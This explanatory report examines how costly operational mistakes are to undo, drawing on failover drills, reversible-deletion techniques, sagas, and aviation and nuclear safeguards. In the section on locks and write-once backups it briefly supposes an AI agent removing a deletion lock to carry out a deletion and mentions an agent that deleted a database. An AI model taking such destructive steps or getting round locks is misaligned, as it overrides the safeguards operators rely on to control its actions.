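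| Undo cost | $160,000 | $2,000 |

The failover's 90 minutes might consist of 10 to notice the mistake, 15 to decide to go back, 25 to switch and 40 to settle. The two-minute figure for the flag holds only if someone is watching. If nobody notices for half an hour that it was the wrong flag, and customers lose a working feature in the meantime, the cost rises to $32,000.

These costs apply only if the responder guessed wrong. If the failover has a 40% chance of being a mistake and the flag change has a 70% chance, their expected undo costs are $64,000 and $1,400.

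An average can hide the worst outcome. Undoing the failover costs $120,000 in 49 cases out of 50, but $2.12 million in the other. A company that couldn't survive the larger bill should consider it separately from the average.

The loss per minute should include only losses that the action or its undo causes, because a checkout that was already down would have kept losing sales anyway. The loss also changes through the day. Netflix tracks how many customers successfully start a video each second and compares the figure with those from the same time a day and a week earlier, according to *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (Ramanujam, 2018). A shop could do the same with completed orders.

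Timing each stage separately shows which one takes longest. Netflix used to need about 45 minutes to move its customers out of a failing region, one of three groups of data centres it rented from AWS. About 35 of those minutes were spent waiting for the other two regions to start enough servers. Netflix was already paying for spare capacity there, so it began keeping servers running in reserve. Adding them took about four minutes, and the whole move took seven. Those seven minutes cover only leaving the region, so anyone estimating an undo also needs to know how long it takes to move customers back.

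### Estimating the blast radius

The loss per minute depends on how many customers an action affects. Engineers can start with a dependency map, which shows how programs rely on one another. If the shop's checkout, stock program and customer accounts all use the eastern database, a bad failover disrupts all three, and their share of sales gives a first estimate of the loss.

Dropbox used traffic to map the dependencies between its services, because people leave things out when they draw such maps from memory. The software that the services use to call each other recorded many of the dependencies, and network records showed connections that bypassed it. Configuration files showed where each service ran. Dropbox used these records to find services that depended on San Jose alone, then helped their owners make the major ones work elsewhere.

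In a rehearsal, Dropbox unplugged one of its two Dallas data centres, expecting no effect on users. Its worldwide availability began to fall because services in the second building relied on file-storage proxies in the first, and staff ended the test after about four minutes. A few weeks later, Dropbox drained its critical local services and unplugged both buildings for 30 minutes, with no effect on availability.

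The test that shut down half of the Dallas site was worse than the one that shut down all of it. Hardson-Hurley and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between the buildings, which left services in the second building running without something they needed. Estimating the blast radius from the amount of equipment switched off would have ranked the two tests in the wrong order.

Cloudflare's PDX-04 data centre lost all power on November 2, 2023. The Stack reported that dependencies nobody had recognised then stopped the planned failover from finishing. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, dates the resulting outage from 11:44 UTC that day to 04:25 on November 4, although most of the control plane was working at a recovery site by 17:57 on the first day. Cloudflare had previously taken its other two data centres offline, separately and together,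 and had turned off the part of PDX-04 designed to survive such a loss. It missed some dependencies because it had never turned off the whole building, which Prince admits in a passage quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Cloudflare Outage*.

A dry run gives a different kind of estimate by listing what a command would change without changing it. A responder who expects to delete 14 rows and sees 14,200 on the list will stop. A list that described each target could have shown Atlassian's staff that they were about to delete 883 whole sites instead of one app on each. But a dry run normally lists only direct targets. For a cache restart, it would list the cache program but not the database that would then receive 20 times its usual load.

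In staged exposure, operators make the change for a few customers first, then for more if nothing goes wrong. Dropbox rehearses parts of its failover this way, moving a single database cluster or 1% of its traffic to another region and back. The early stages can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the first 500 will encounter it. Overload may not appear until the last stage, because 1% of the traffic won't use up the standby's capacity.

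### What drills have found

Drills replace some of these guesses with measurements. In a restore test, staff load a backup onto a spare machine, time how long that takes and check how recent the newest order is. They can compare the results with the RTO and RPO. In a failover exercise, they move live work to the standby and back again. They can also practise a rollback by returning one or two servers to the previous release while nothing is wrong.

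Google's disaster tests, called DiRT, began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes them as an annual exercise lasting several days, in which staff break live systems and keep key experts from helping.

In one test, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near its headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but those services failed when the testers disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also broke the login systems in unexpected ways, locking most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere could have taken over the on-call work, but the system for redirecting alerts to them was down. An approvals system moved to another site, but nobody could use it to approve anything because everyone with that authority was at headquarters.

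Other problems had little to do with computers. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 found it the next time, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. At a data centre running on generators, staff who didn't know the emergency spending procedure found a colleague willing to put a six-figure fuel bill on a personal credit card. Problems like these lengthen the time it takes to decide, which is easy to underestimate when the undo itself is a single command.

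Google's disaster recovery testing (DiRT) takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused real outages and lost revenue. Google requires a plan to reverse each test and has a central team ready to step in. A service that is already known to fail a test can skip it, but Google counts the skipped test as a failure.

In May 2020, the script running a Dropbox failover stopped halfway, and Dropbox was down for 47 minutes. The company then rebuilt the tool, set rules for when to abort, and began practising failovers monthly instead of quarterly. The number of people needed fell from 30 to fewer than five. Each failover caused 8 to 9 minutes of downtime in early 2021 and 4 to 5 minutes later that year. Even at the lower figure, twelve drills a year cause 48 to 60 minutes of downtime, slightly more than the outage that prompted them. Whether the drills are worthwhile depends on how much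 longer an unpractised failover would take in a real disaster.

Blohowiak (2018) reports in *Availability, Latency, and Cost* that failovers at Netflix once needed everyone's help and involved vice-presidents. They had since become routine and usually ended with a short e-mail saying all was well.

### What regulators ask for

Bank supervisors have begun asking for similar evidence. The European Central Bank (2024) gave 109 banks a scenario in which a cyberattack had succeeded. All answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery and prove that it had worked. Tuominen (2024), in *Enhancing banks’ resilience against cyber threats*, concluded for the central bank that banks had recovery plans but still needed to ensure they could meet their recovery objectives in the worst cases. The consultancy KPMG (2024) listed the gap between defined and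 actual recovery times first among the lessons from the exercise.

The public can't see how large that gap was. Baudino (2026), in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, notes that supervisors disclose very little about such tests, partly to avoid helping attackers. She also warns that banks' answers may tend to meet their RTOs and RPOs "by default", and says supervisors should ideally be able to challenge them. A bank answering on paper can repeat its target. The Bank of England's 2024 test likewise asked firms to model the effects of an attack, which shows how well they understand the problem but doesn't measure how long recovery takes.

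The scenario can prevent some of this optimism. In an earlier Danish test that Baudino describes, the supervisor told banks that an outside supplier would need about a week to get their systems working, and didn't let them assume they could restore the systems themselves. One published lesson was to make cautious assumptions about recovery times.

Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes a later Danish test that covered 11 organisations at once. According to the report, most contingency plans assume that the rest of the sector is working normally. In the test scenario, attackers had been altering trading data for weeks, so the backups might be wrong too. A restore test that only checks whether the database starts would not detect such errors.

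### What thirty successes prove

The retailer's estimate assumed a 2% chance that undoing the failover would fail. Thirty drills without a failure would not be enough to confirm that figure. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would still be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. Thirty clean drills therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 10%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

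The real rate may be much lower, but the drills alone can't show that. At 10%, the fallback adds $200,000 to the estimate instead of $40,000, which doubles the undo cost to $320,000. Supporting the 2% figure would take 149 clean drills, or more than twelve years of monthly practice. If each drill disrupted the service for five minutes, all 149 would cost the retailer $745,000.

The calculation also requires the drills to be independent, because restoring the same backup thirty times in one afternoon mostly shows that this one backup works.

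Testing the steps of a failover separately is less disruptive. Dropbox's new tool divides a failover into small tasks that staff can run alone, so each task can build up a long record without repeated disruption to the whole service. This doesn't test how the steps work together, and Google reserves its large exercises mainly for those less-tested connections. Operators can also use failovers in everyday work. Lynch (2025), in *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts*, reports that Netflix now runs in four regions and uses partial or complete failovers to cope with sudden shifts in demand. Each failover gives Netflix more experience of moving traffic under real load.

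### When the drill is easier than the emergency

Many drills take place at quiet hours, when a backlog clears quickly and the standby has plenty of spare capacity. Dropbox dealt with this by running from the standby region for increasingly long periods, first an hour, then four hours, a day, and eventually more than a month. A run of at least a day includes the daily traffic peak, and a month-long run can also reveal problems caused by new releases.

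Restore tests on small data sets are misleading in a similar way. If a 20-gigabyte test database takes 12 minutes to restore, a three-terabyte one takes 30 hours at the same speed. A 12-minute restore also gives staff no practice at handing over between shifts.

Staff can prepare for a test when they know its date. When Dropbox unplugged its San Jose site on November 18, 2021, about 30 people were on the call, and three people were ready in each of the site's three buildings with spare parts and photographs of the cabling. Staff had already drained the remaining traffic and turned off alerts and automatic repairs. Dropbox ran without San Jose for 30 minutes with no effect on worldwide availability, though some internal services had unexpected problems. The test was strong evidence that Dropbox could operate without the site, but it couldn't measure how long staff would take to notice a sudden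 loss or how many recent changes would be missing from the copies elsewhere.

Surprise drills measure some of the cost of undoing an action. Dropbox held one failover with only an hour's warning, and in March 2025 FSOR, which coordinates crisis response in Denmark's financial sector, tested without notice whether its members could assemble quickly. Surprise makes a drill riskier, so a company should probably fix the faults found in its announced drills before it runs surprise ones.

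Even a realistic drill goes out of date. If there is a 2% chance each week that a system change breaks the undo, the chance that it no longer works is about 8% four weeks after a successful drill, 23% after a quarter and 41% after half a year. Old successes also count for less when calculating the failure rate, because by the thirtieth monthly drill, the system tested in the first is nearly two and a half years out of date.

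## How can an irreversible operation be made reversible before it is run?

Engineers cannot undo a deletion that destroys the only copy, so they have to change the operation itself. Most methods split it into a reversible step and a later permanent one, which leaves time to notice a mistake. For example, when a database column is being replaced, expand-and-contract keeps the old column until no program needs it.

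### Marking data as deleted

If an employee at the kitchenware shop deletes a customer's account, soft deletion only writes the date in a "deleted at" column, and ordinary programs ignore any row with a date there. Support staff can restore the account by clearing the date. After a fixed delay, a scheduled job purges the row, permanently erasing its data.

Google's *Data Integrity* lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays before deleted data is permanently erased. Google sees little reason to wait longer than 60 days, because most hijacked accounts and data problems are discovered by then. But in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that nobody noticed for weeks or months, so some would probably have been discovered only after the delay ended.

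Soft deletion protects data only from programs that use the column. A script that runs the database's real delete command bypasses it, and Google found that its worst sudden losses came from developers writing deletion code for systems they didn't know well. A storage provider can guard against this by keeping deleted data out of customers' reach for a while before destroying it, which Google calls lazy deletion. Noer and Roth (2024) announced a similar feature for Google's cloud storage as protection against both accidents and intruders. Tigris' *Soft delete deep dive* describes a recycle bin that also covers whole buckets, the containers that hold stored files.

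A common objection to soft deletion is that every query must leave out the deleted rows. If a developer forgets, the shop's newsletter goes to people who have closed their accounts. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison relays another developer's suggestion to move deleted records into a separate table. Ordinary queries stay simple and old records are easy to expire, but staff have to restore records by hand.

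### Switching something off before removing it

Staff can disable a server that seems unused, wait for complaints and remove it only if none arrive. Engineers call this a scream test. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how the company used one before moving to the cloud. Microsoft expected to find a few unused machines and found that about 15% were unused.

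A system administrator writing for Red Hat describes a 30-day process for retiring a machine, which involves warning users, unplugging the machine from the network for two weeks, and then disposing of it. Unplugging the network cable is less drastic than switching the machine off because the machine keeps what it has in memory.

Two weeks without complaints is weak evidence, though. If a job runs on one day in every 30, a randomly chosen two-week test has a 53% chance of missing it (16 ÷ 30). Microsoft found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year. Some failures, such as a backup job that stops running, also produce no complaints.

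### Snapshots and branches

Staff can also save a copy just before a risky change. *Database versioning with snapshots*, a December 2025 guide from the database provider Neon, advises developers of AI agents to take a snapshot at the start of each session and before any change to the database's structure.

Neon makes restoring a snapshot reversible by keeping the replaced database, with "(old)" added to its name. It creates a new database from the snapshot and moves the connection address there, so programs need no new settings. Staff can recover from a mistaken restore until somebody deletes the old database to save money. Any program that connects before the move finishes may still reach the old data. Neon's paid plans include ten snapshots, which a busy agent could use up in a day.

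A copy-on-write branch is a working copy that shares stored data with the original and saves only the differences. According to SingleStore's *Database Branching*, updated in June 2026, creating a branch copies nothing in long-term storage, and deleting it leaves the original intact. An agent can delete records on a branch, let a person inspect the result, and then run the same command on the live database. The live data may have changed in the meantime, so the agent should check again which rows the command will delete before running it there.

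In DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), Columbia University researchers simulated an agent that explores many possible changes at once. Out of 1,000 planned steps, Neon completed 33 before reaching its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt, which creates branches with little overhead but reads data more slowly, completed 170 in two hours. These results matter less for repairs, where one or two branches are usually enough.

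A database branch also leaves out the other things an agent changes. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) provides a common way to save an agent's whole environment, including its files and the memory of running programs. Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* (February 2026) describes checkpoints that keep code and database in sync. Replit lets users include the development database when they go back to a checkpoint, but leaves it unchanged by default, so the restored code may have to work with newer data, as it would after an ordinary release rollback.

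### A replica that runs eight hours late

GitLab keeps a PostgreSQL replica that applies every change eight hours late, in addition to its ordinary replicas. *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) explains how GitLab used it to recover a user's data in October 2018.

A user had deleted a label, along with its links to issues and proposed code changes. Staff paused the database's delayed replica so it wouldn't repeat the deletion. They then let it catch up at full speed to just before the deletion, exported the label and its links, and imported them into the live database, so users kept everything they had done since.

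Catching the replica up took 50 minutes, and the whole recovery took 90. Fetching the full two-terabyte backup would have taken about five hours, and staff would then have had to replay the changes made since. If the replica had run slightly too far, staff would have had to start again, possibly from that backup.

If nobody notices a deletion for nine hours, the delayed replica has lost the data too. The replica also holds only the database's contents. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* describes a special procedure for projects deleted less than eight hours ago, but restoration doesn't recover container images (packaged programs) or files from automated builds.

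### Locks and write-once backups

A deletion lock blocks deletion of a resource until someone removes the lock. This stops a mistyped command or a script aimed at the wrong database. It does little against an agent whose account can remove locks, since the agent may remove the lock and proceed with the deletion. The permission to unlock should therefore belong to a different account.

A write-once backup is stricter because the storage system refuses every request to change or delete the copy, even from its owner, until an expiry date that staff choose when they save it. Vanlightly lists secure read-only backups among the controls a company needs before an agent acts. A write-once copy would have survived the PocketOS agent's deletion. But the owner can't correct mistakes either, so if someone sets the expiry to seven years instead of seven weeks, the owner pays for seven years of storage.

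### Holding messages and payments

Restoring a saved copy cannot recall an e-mail or a payment. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how to postpone such actions in database transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. It calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as paying out cash from a machine. The system lists real actions and carries them out only once the transaction has succeeded. If the transaction fails, the system discards the list.

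The shop could have its script write the refunds for the 300 double charges to a holding table instead of paying them immediately. A separate program would then compare their total with the amount overcharged. If the script had mistaken pence for pounds, the total would be 100 times too high, and the shop would not pay the refunds.

A crash can still interrupt the release of the list. Gray's solution is to number each action so the system can ignore any it has already carried out. For refunds, this works only if the payment company also checks the numbers.

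### An order that fails halfway

Some work can't be queued until every step is ready, because each step depends on an answer from outside. For example, a shop has to ask a courier whether it is available, and the shop can't lock its stock records for hours while it waits because other customers need them.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed breaking long transactions into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend the steps already completed.

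Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, work through a bookshop's order. The same order for one of the kitchenware shop's copper pans would look like this:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Take one pan off the stock count | Add it back and e-mail the customer |
| Pack the pan | Unpack it |
| Charge the customer £120 | Refund £120 |
| Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

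The shop packs the pan and charges the customer at the same time. As each step succeeds, the software stores its compensating step. If no courier is available, the software issues the refund and asks staff to unpack the pan, in either order, and only then adds the pan to the stock count. If it updated the count earlier, the website might sell a pan that was still sealed in someone else's parcel.

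If the charge fails instead, staff have to unpack the pan if they had finished packing it. If they hadn't, the software only has to correct the stock count. When a compensating step fails, the software calls a person.

Afterwards the pan is back on the shelf and the customer has the £120 again, but the saga has not restored the earlier state. The customer's bank statement shows a charge and a refund, and their inbox contains an apologetic e-mail. Another customer may have seen "out of stock" in the meantime and bought a pan elsewhere.

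The remaining trace is sometimes desirable. Gray points out that accountants never alter the books but correct an error by adding a new entry, so that the history stays complete.

A saga may also contain a step after which it can no longer be rolled back. arc42's *Saga Pattern* calls this step the pivot and requires that the software be able to repeat every later step until it succeeds. Microsoft similarly advises putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks. For the shop, the pivot might be when the courier drives away, so the shop should check the address before then.

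### Removing one bad operation from a database's history

Sagas need a compensating step for every planned action, but a mistake has no such step because nobody planned it. When the faulty script cut 500 prices, restoring the whole database to its 10:00 state would have erased 212 orders. In *NoSQL Undo*, Matos and Correia describe a tool that removes chosen operations from a database's history and keeps the correct ones that came later. They tested it on MongoDB, a database that already logs every change for its replicas to copy.

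The tool can recover a database in two ways. Full recovery loads an old snapshot into a new database and replays the log, skipping the bad operations. Focused recovery repairs only the damaged records. It works out in memory what each record would contain without the bad operation, then replaces the damaged record with that version.

Removing a single operation took about one second with focused recovery and about 700 seconds with full recovery. The two took about equally long at around 5,000 bad operations, and beyond that full recovery was faster because it had fewer operations left to replay. Matos and Correia also recommend full recovery when more than 60% of operations are bad. The two thresholds agree only for a log of about 8,300 operations, but their main result is for a log of a million. The crossover point is therefore a rough guide at best. Focused recovery also slows down for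 a record that has changed many thousands of times.

The database has to stop serving customers during either kind of recovery. One second of downtime is tolerable, but 700 seconds is nearly 12 minutes. MongoDB also overwrites its oldest log entries, so the tool needs a separate copy of the log to reach further back. In the tests, that copy took up 120 megabytes for a 100-megabyte database. Copying the log reduced the number of operations the database could handle by 6% to 8% when programs sent requests in parallel, and by 20% to 30% when they waited for each reply.

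The tool doesn't track which records used values from others. If an order copied the pan's wrong £12 price, removing the price change leaves £12 on the order. Matos and Correia mention an earlier system, Phoenix, that records these dependencies, but this can take a lot of resources. Gray cites a finding that the dependency information grows exponentially.

### Deleting a database that seems unused

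Suppose the shop once ran a wedding-list service whose 200-gigabyte database has received no queries for three weeks. An agent looking for ways to save money suggests deleting the database.

Deleting the database directly takes one command. The cloud provider removes the database and its automatic snapshots, as happened to Grigorev's course site. Ten days later, the monthly tax report fails because it reads old wedding orders from that database. The data was unrecoverable as soon as the command ran, but nobody knew that anyone needed it.

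A staged deletion uses several of the methods above:

| Day | What staff do | What going back takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record the database's owner, permissions and encryption key, and announce the removal | Nothing |
| 1 | Block all logins but leave the database running | One minute to unblock them |
| 10 | The tax report fails, so staff unblock the logins, move the report to another source and block them again | One minute |
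| 45 | Save a final copy in a second account and restore it to a spare server as a test | Nothing |
| 46 | Delete the database | About two hours to restore the copy |
| 136 | Delete the copy and its encryption key | Impossible |

Staff wait until Day 45 so that the test includes another month-end. They make the final copy after blocking the logins for the last time, because a copy from Day 1 would lack anything written on Day 10. The test on Day 45 should include reading the data. GitLab does this daily with its own backups, restoring them to a new server and running queries on the result.

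Staff can safely restore the database until they destroy the copy or its key on Day 136. They could lose that option much earlier by accident. Once the database is gone, nothing uses the key day to day, so another clean-up might delete it as unused on Day 60. The copy would still appear in the list of backups, but nobody could read it. Staff should therefore lock the key as well as the copy. They should also keep the list of permissions, because without it no program could log in to the restored database and the outage would continue.

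### Costs and objections

Storage is often the smallest cost. Keeping the 200-gigabyte copy for three months would cost $30 at five cents per gigabyte per month, and staff time probably costs more. Delay can also be risky because attackers often get in through unused servers, according to Microsoft. Blocking logins helps, but someone still has to install security updates until Day 46.

Separate backups may not match. Suppose a shop copies its product database at 02:00 and its photographs at 02:40. If an employee replaces a photograph at 02:20, the restored database will point to a picture that the photograph backup does not contain. Google warns that staff then have to work out how restored data relates to live data and to other restored data. Pausing all changes during both backups would prevent this, but it would also stop employees from working.

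Privacy rules can conflict with a long undo window. If a customer asks the shop to erase her personal data, a soft deletion only hides it, and a write-once backup may hold it for months. Google considers lazy deletion impractical for systems that must guarantee destruction within a reasonable time. *Data retention in a distributed system*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that a system can lose deletion notices when their queue overflows, and that changing a phone number should count as deleting the old one. Restoring a backup can bring back data the shop has already erased, so the shop needs a list of those deletions to reapply.

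The shop could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes every copy of the data unreadable, including the write-once copies, as long as no copy of the key survives. The same thing happened by accident on Day 60, and it is just as permanent when done on purpose, so the shop should confirm the request before destroying the key.

Being able to undo mistakes may also make people careless. Suppose staff wrongly delete one thing a year, always permanently. A new undo feature recovers 90% of wrong deletions, but staff now check less and make ten a year. They still permanently lose one thing a year, and must also carry out nine recoveries. Similarly, GitLab had no disk snapshots of its database in 2017 because it wrongly trusted its other backups.

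People may also expect an undo where none exists. Railway had two ways to delete a volume, but only one had a delay, so its customers might have expected to be able to undo either. A system could reduce this confusion by answering every delete command with the exact time until which the data can be recovered, or a warning that it can't be.

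## How do aviation and nuclear operations guard actions that cannot be taken back?

A pilot with an engine on fire has seconds to act, so the response cannot be split into a reversible step and a permanent one days or weeks later, as a deletion can. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators instead try to make drastic actions hard to do by accident, and often require a second person to check them.

### Guards against a stray hand

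The simplest guard is a hinged cover that a pilot has to lift to reach a switch. The Boeing 737 has one over the switch that disconnects a generator from its engine. Pilots use this switch if the generator's drive is failing, and nobody can reconnect the drive until the aircraft is on the ground.

Fuel switches need a quicker guard because pilots use them on every flight. *Engine Fuel and Control* (2018), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes Boeing's version. The pilot has to lift the switch while moving it between the positions that supply and cut off fuel, so a bump from a hand or a bag shouldn't move it. Some 737 operators had found switches installed with this lock disengaged. The FAA recommended testing on the ground whether the switch moves without being lifted, but did not require this.

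A Delta Air Lines flight in June 1987 shows why such guards exist. The pilot of a Boeing 767 climbing out of Los Angeles meant to press an engine-control button but pulled two fuel cutoff knobs about two inches away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-232 N103DA, Tuesday 30 June 1987* (2012). Both engines stopped at about 2,200 feet. The crew reportedly restarted them at 600 feet over the Pacific, and all 202 people were unhurt. This was reportedly the second such mistake, and guards were added afterward.

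A guard helps when a pilot reaches for the wrong control, but it doesn't stop a pilot who has decided to shut down the right-hand engine when the left one is failing, because that pilot will lift the switch correctly.

### Agreeing aloud before acting

Spoken confirmation is meant to catch wrong decisions. Boeing's emergency checklists for the 737 mark certain steps "Confirm", including closing a thrust lever, cutting an engine's fuel and disconnecting a generator. One pilot identifies the control, and the other checks that it is the correct one and agrees aloud before anyone moves it.

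For an engine fire, the crew first closes the thrust lever, then cuts the fuel, then pulls the fire switch, confirming each step. Closing the thrust lever is easy to reverse, so this order gives a crew that has picked the wrong engine a chance to notice before cutting its fuel.

Boeing drops the confirmation when both engines have lost thrust. The pilots then have to cut and restore the fuel quickly to restart the engines, and there is no healthy engine left to shut down by mistake.

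### Two crews that shut down the working engine

On January 8, 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland 737 flying from London to Belfast. The British investigators' report describes heavy vibration and smoke in the cockpit. When the captain asked which engine was failing, the first officer started to say the left, then said the right.

The crew throttled back the right engine and the vibration eased, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. The vibration had actually eased because they switched off the automatic throttle in the process, which let the damaged left engine settle at lower power. About two minutes after the blade broke, they shut down the healthy right engine.

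The crew flew on the damaged engine for more than a quarter of an hour, which gave them time to restart the good one. The captain began to review what had happened, but a radio call interrupted and the crew never finished. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots when the captain announced that the trouble was on the right. On the approach to East Midlands Airport, the left engine failed completely. The crew tried to restart the right one, but the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth less than a minute later, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

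The crew of TransAsia Flight 235 had much less time. On February 4, 2015, the twin-propeller aircraft crashed into Taipei's Keelung River, three nautical miles from the airport it had just left, according to the Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016). AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) reports that an intermittent fault in the right engine's automatic feathering unit may have started the sequence of events. Feathering turns a propeller's blades edge-on to the air, so the propeller stops producing thrust.

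The captain shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). Chen and Jiang report in the South China Morning Post that eight seconds before the crash he said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle." The crew had tried to restart the engine, but the aircraft stalled too low to recover. The crash killed 43 of the 58 people on board.

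On the cockpit recording, the other pilot asks for a cross-check when the captain is already pulling back the left lever. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident ATR 72-600 (72-212A) B-22816, Wednesday 4 February 2015* reproduces the investigators' findings that neither pilot obtained the relevant engine data from the other and that the captain did not respond properly to the other pilot's input. Chen and Jiang report that the captain had also failed a simulator check the year before for not knowing enough about engine failure.

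At Kegworth both pilots took part in the confirmation and agreed on the wrong engine. In Taipei the second pilot objected, but the captain didn't wait. A rule that both pilots must agree would have helped in Taipei if the captain had followed it, whereas at Kegworth the pilots needed to reread the engine instruments separately before comparing answers.

These accidents can't show how often confirmation works, because a crew that catches a mistake before moving the lever rarely ends up in an accident report.

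### The fuel switches on Air India 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) gives these times from the flight recorder and air traffic control:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | It reaches its highest speed. Immediately afterwards, both fuel switches go from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart |
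| 08:08:52 | The left engine's switch returns to "run" |
| 08:08:56 | The right engine's switch returns to "run" |
| 08:09:05 | A pilot sends a distress call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

To undo a fuel cutoff, the crew only has to return the switch to "run", and the engine's computer then manages the restart. Both engines relit. When the recording stopped, 19 seconds after the first switch returned to "run", the left engine had begun to recover, but the right one was still losing speed despite repeated injections of fuel. The Delta crew recovered from the same loss of fuel because it happened at 2,200 feet.

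In planning terms, the shutdown was reversible from one state but not from the other, even though the switches and the engines' restart logic worked in much the same way. An undo is useful only if there is enough time left to notice the problem, decide what to do, act, and let the system settle.

Investigators have not said why the switches changed position. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The preliminary report doesn't identify the speakers. It also notes that Air India had not carried out the FAA's recommended lock inspections, because they were advisory, and that nobody had reported a fault with this aircraft's fuel switches since 2023. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the report contains no conclusion.

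The evidence since then is limited. In July 2026 the government told parliament that an examination had found nothing wrong with a switch's locking mechanism. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) describes it as the crashed aircraft's switch, but The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) links the test to a defect that a pilot reported on a different flight in February 2026. If The New Indian Express is right, the test provides little evidence about the crash.

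An Indian pilots' federation disputes the official reading of the data. *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* (Chitra) reports that the federation's simulator tests suggest the switches stayed in "run" during the first seconds of the flight and that an electrical or system failure may be to blame. On November 18, 2026, the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). No final report had appeared by early December, so the crash is evidence of how little time a restart may have, but it doesn't establish whether a guard or a pilot failed.

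### Watching, checking afterwards and holding a key

Nuclear plants have a second person verify actions in several ways. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) distinguishes concurrent verification, in which two people work side by side and each confirms the right component before and during the action, from independent verification, in which the second person checks the result later and alone. Nuclear weapons crews also use dual control, which makes the action impossible unless both people take part.

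| Arrangement | Suits | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent verification | Actions that do harm at once | Cutting a live cable | The second person may adopt the first one's mistake |
| Independent verification | Errors that do no harm until later | A valve left closed after a test | Too late if the harm is immediate |
| Dual control | Actions that nobody should take alone | Launching a missile | Two people can agree on a mistake |

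In the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, two valves that should have been open were closed, blocking the reactor's emergency feedwater for the first eight minutes. A separate check after the last test could have found them before the accident. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, told plants to have a system for verifying that staff had done such work correctly.

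The Energy Department's guidance has a second person watch a valve being set when checking its position later would mean moving it. For example, the only way to confirm that a valve was left two and a half turns open is to close it and count the turns.

Under the American two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Both people must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In a Minuteman missile control centre, the two officers' key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

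The two-person rule protects mainly against a rogue individual and is weaker when everyone shares the same false belief. In August 2007, US Air Force crews flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several groups were supposed to check the missiles before take-off, and more than one person was present throughout, but nobody noticed the warheads.

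### When the drastic step comes too late

Guards and second opinions delay action, and delay can be more dangerous than acting. A boiling-water reactor has an emergency system that pumps in a boron solution to stop the nuclear reaction if the control rods fail to go in. On many of these reactors, an operator starts the system with a key-locked switch, which also fires small explosive charges to open the valves. The key prevents accidental starts, but one operator can turn it without a second person.

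After a boron injection, the reactor can run again only once staff have cleaned the boron out and replaced the valves' explosive parts. An operator who isn't sure that the rods have failed therefore has a strong reason to wait. The NRC's 1984 rule required automatic injection at plants that received construction permits after July of that year, and at older plants already built with it. Automatic injection avoids the delay caused by an operator's reluctance, but it might release boron when it isn't needed.

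Seawater ruins a reactor because the salt corrodes it. After the tsunami of March 11, 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost power to its cooling systems, and staff used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. According to accounts by the Japanese government's investigation committee and the plant's owner, TEPCO, several people tried to delay using seawater.

At Unit 1, fresh water ran short on the afternoon of March 12, and the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered staff to inject seawater. A hydrogen explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, and injection began at 19:04. About 20 minutes later, a senior TEPCO official at the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop because the government had not yet agreed. Yoshida quietly told staff to carry on, then loudly ordered them to stop so that headquarters would hear, and the pumping continued.

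At Unit 3, the reluctance delayed seawater injection. Staff had prepared to use seawater on the morning of March 13, but a TEPCO colleague at the prime minister's office phoned to say that it would mean scrapping the reactor, so Yoshida had them connect fresh water instead. The fresh water started flowing at 09:25 and ran out at 12:20, and seawater didn't follow until 13:12, which left the reactor without injection for 52 minutes.

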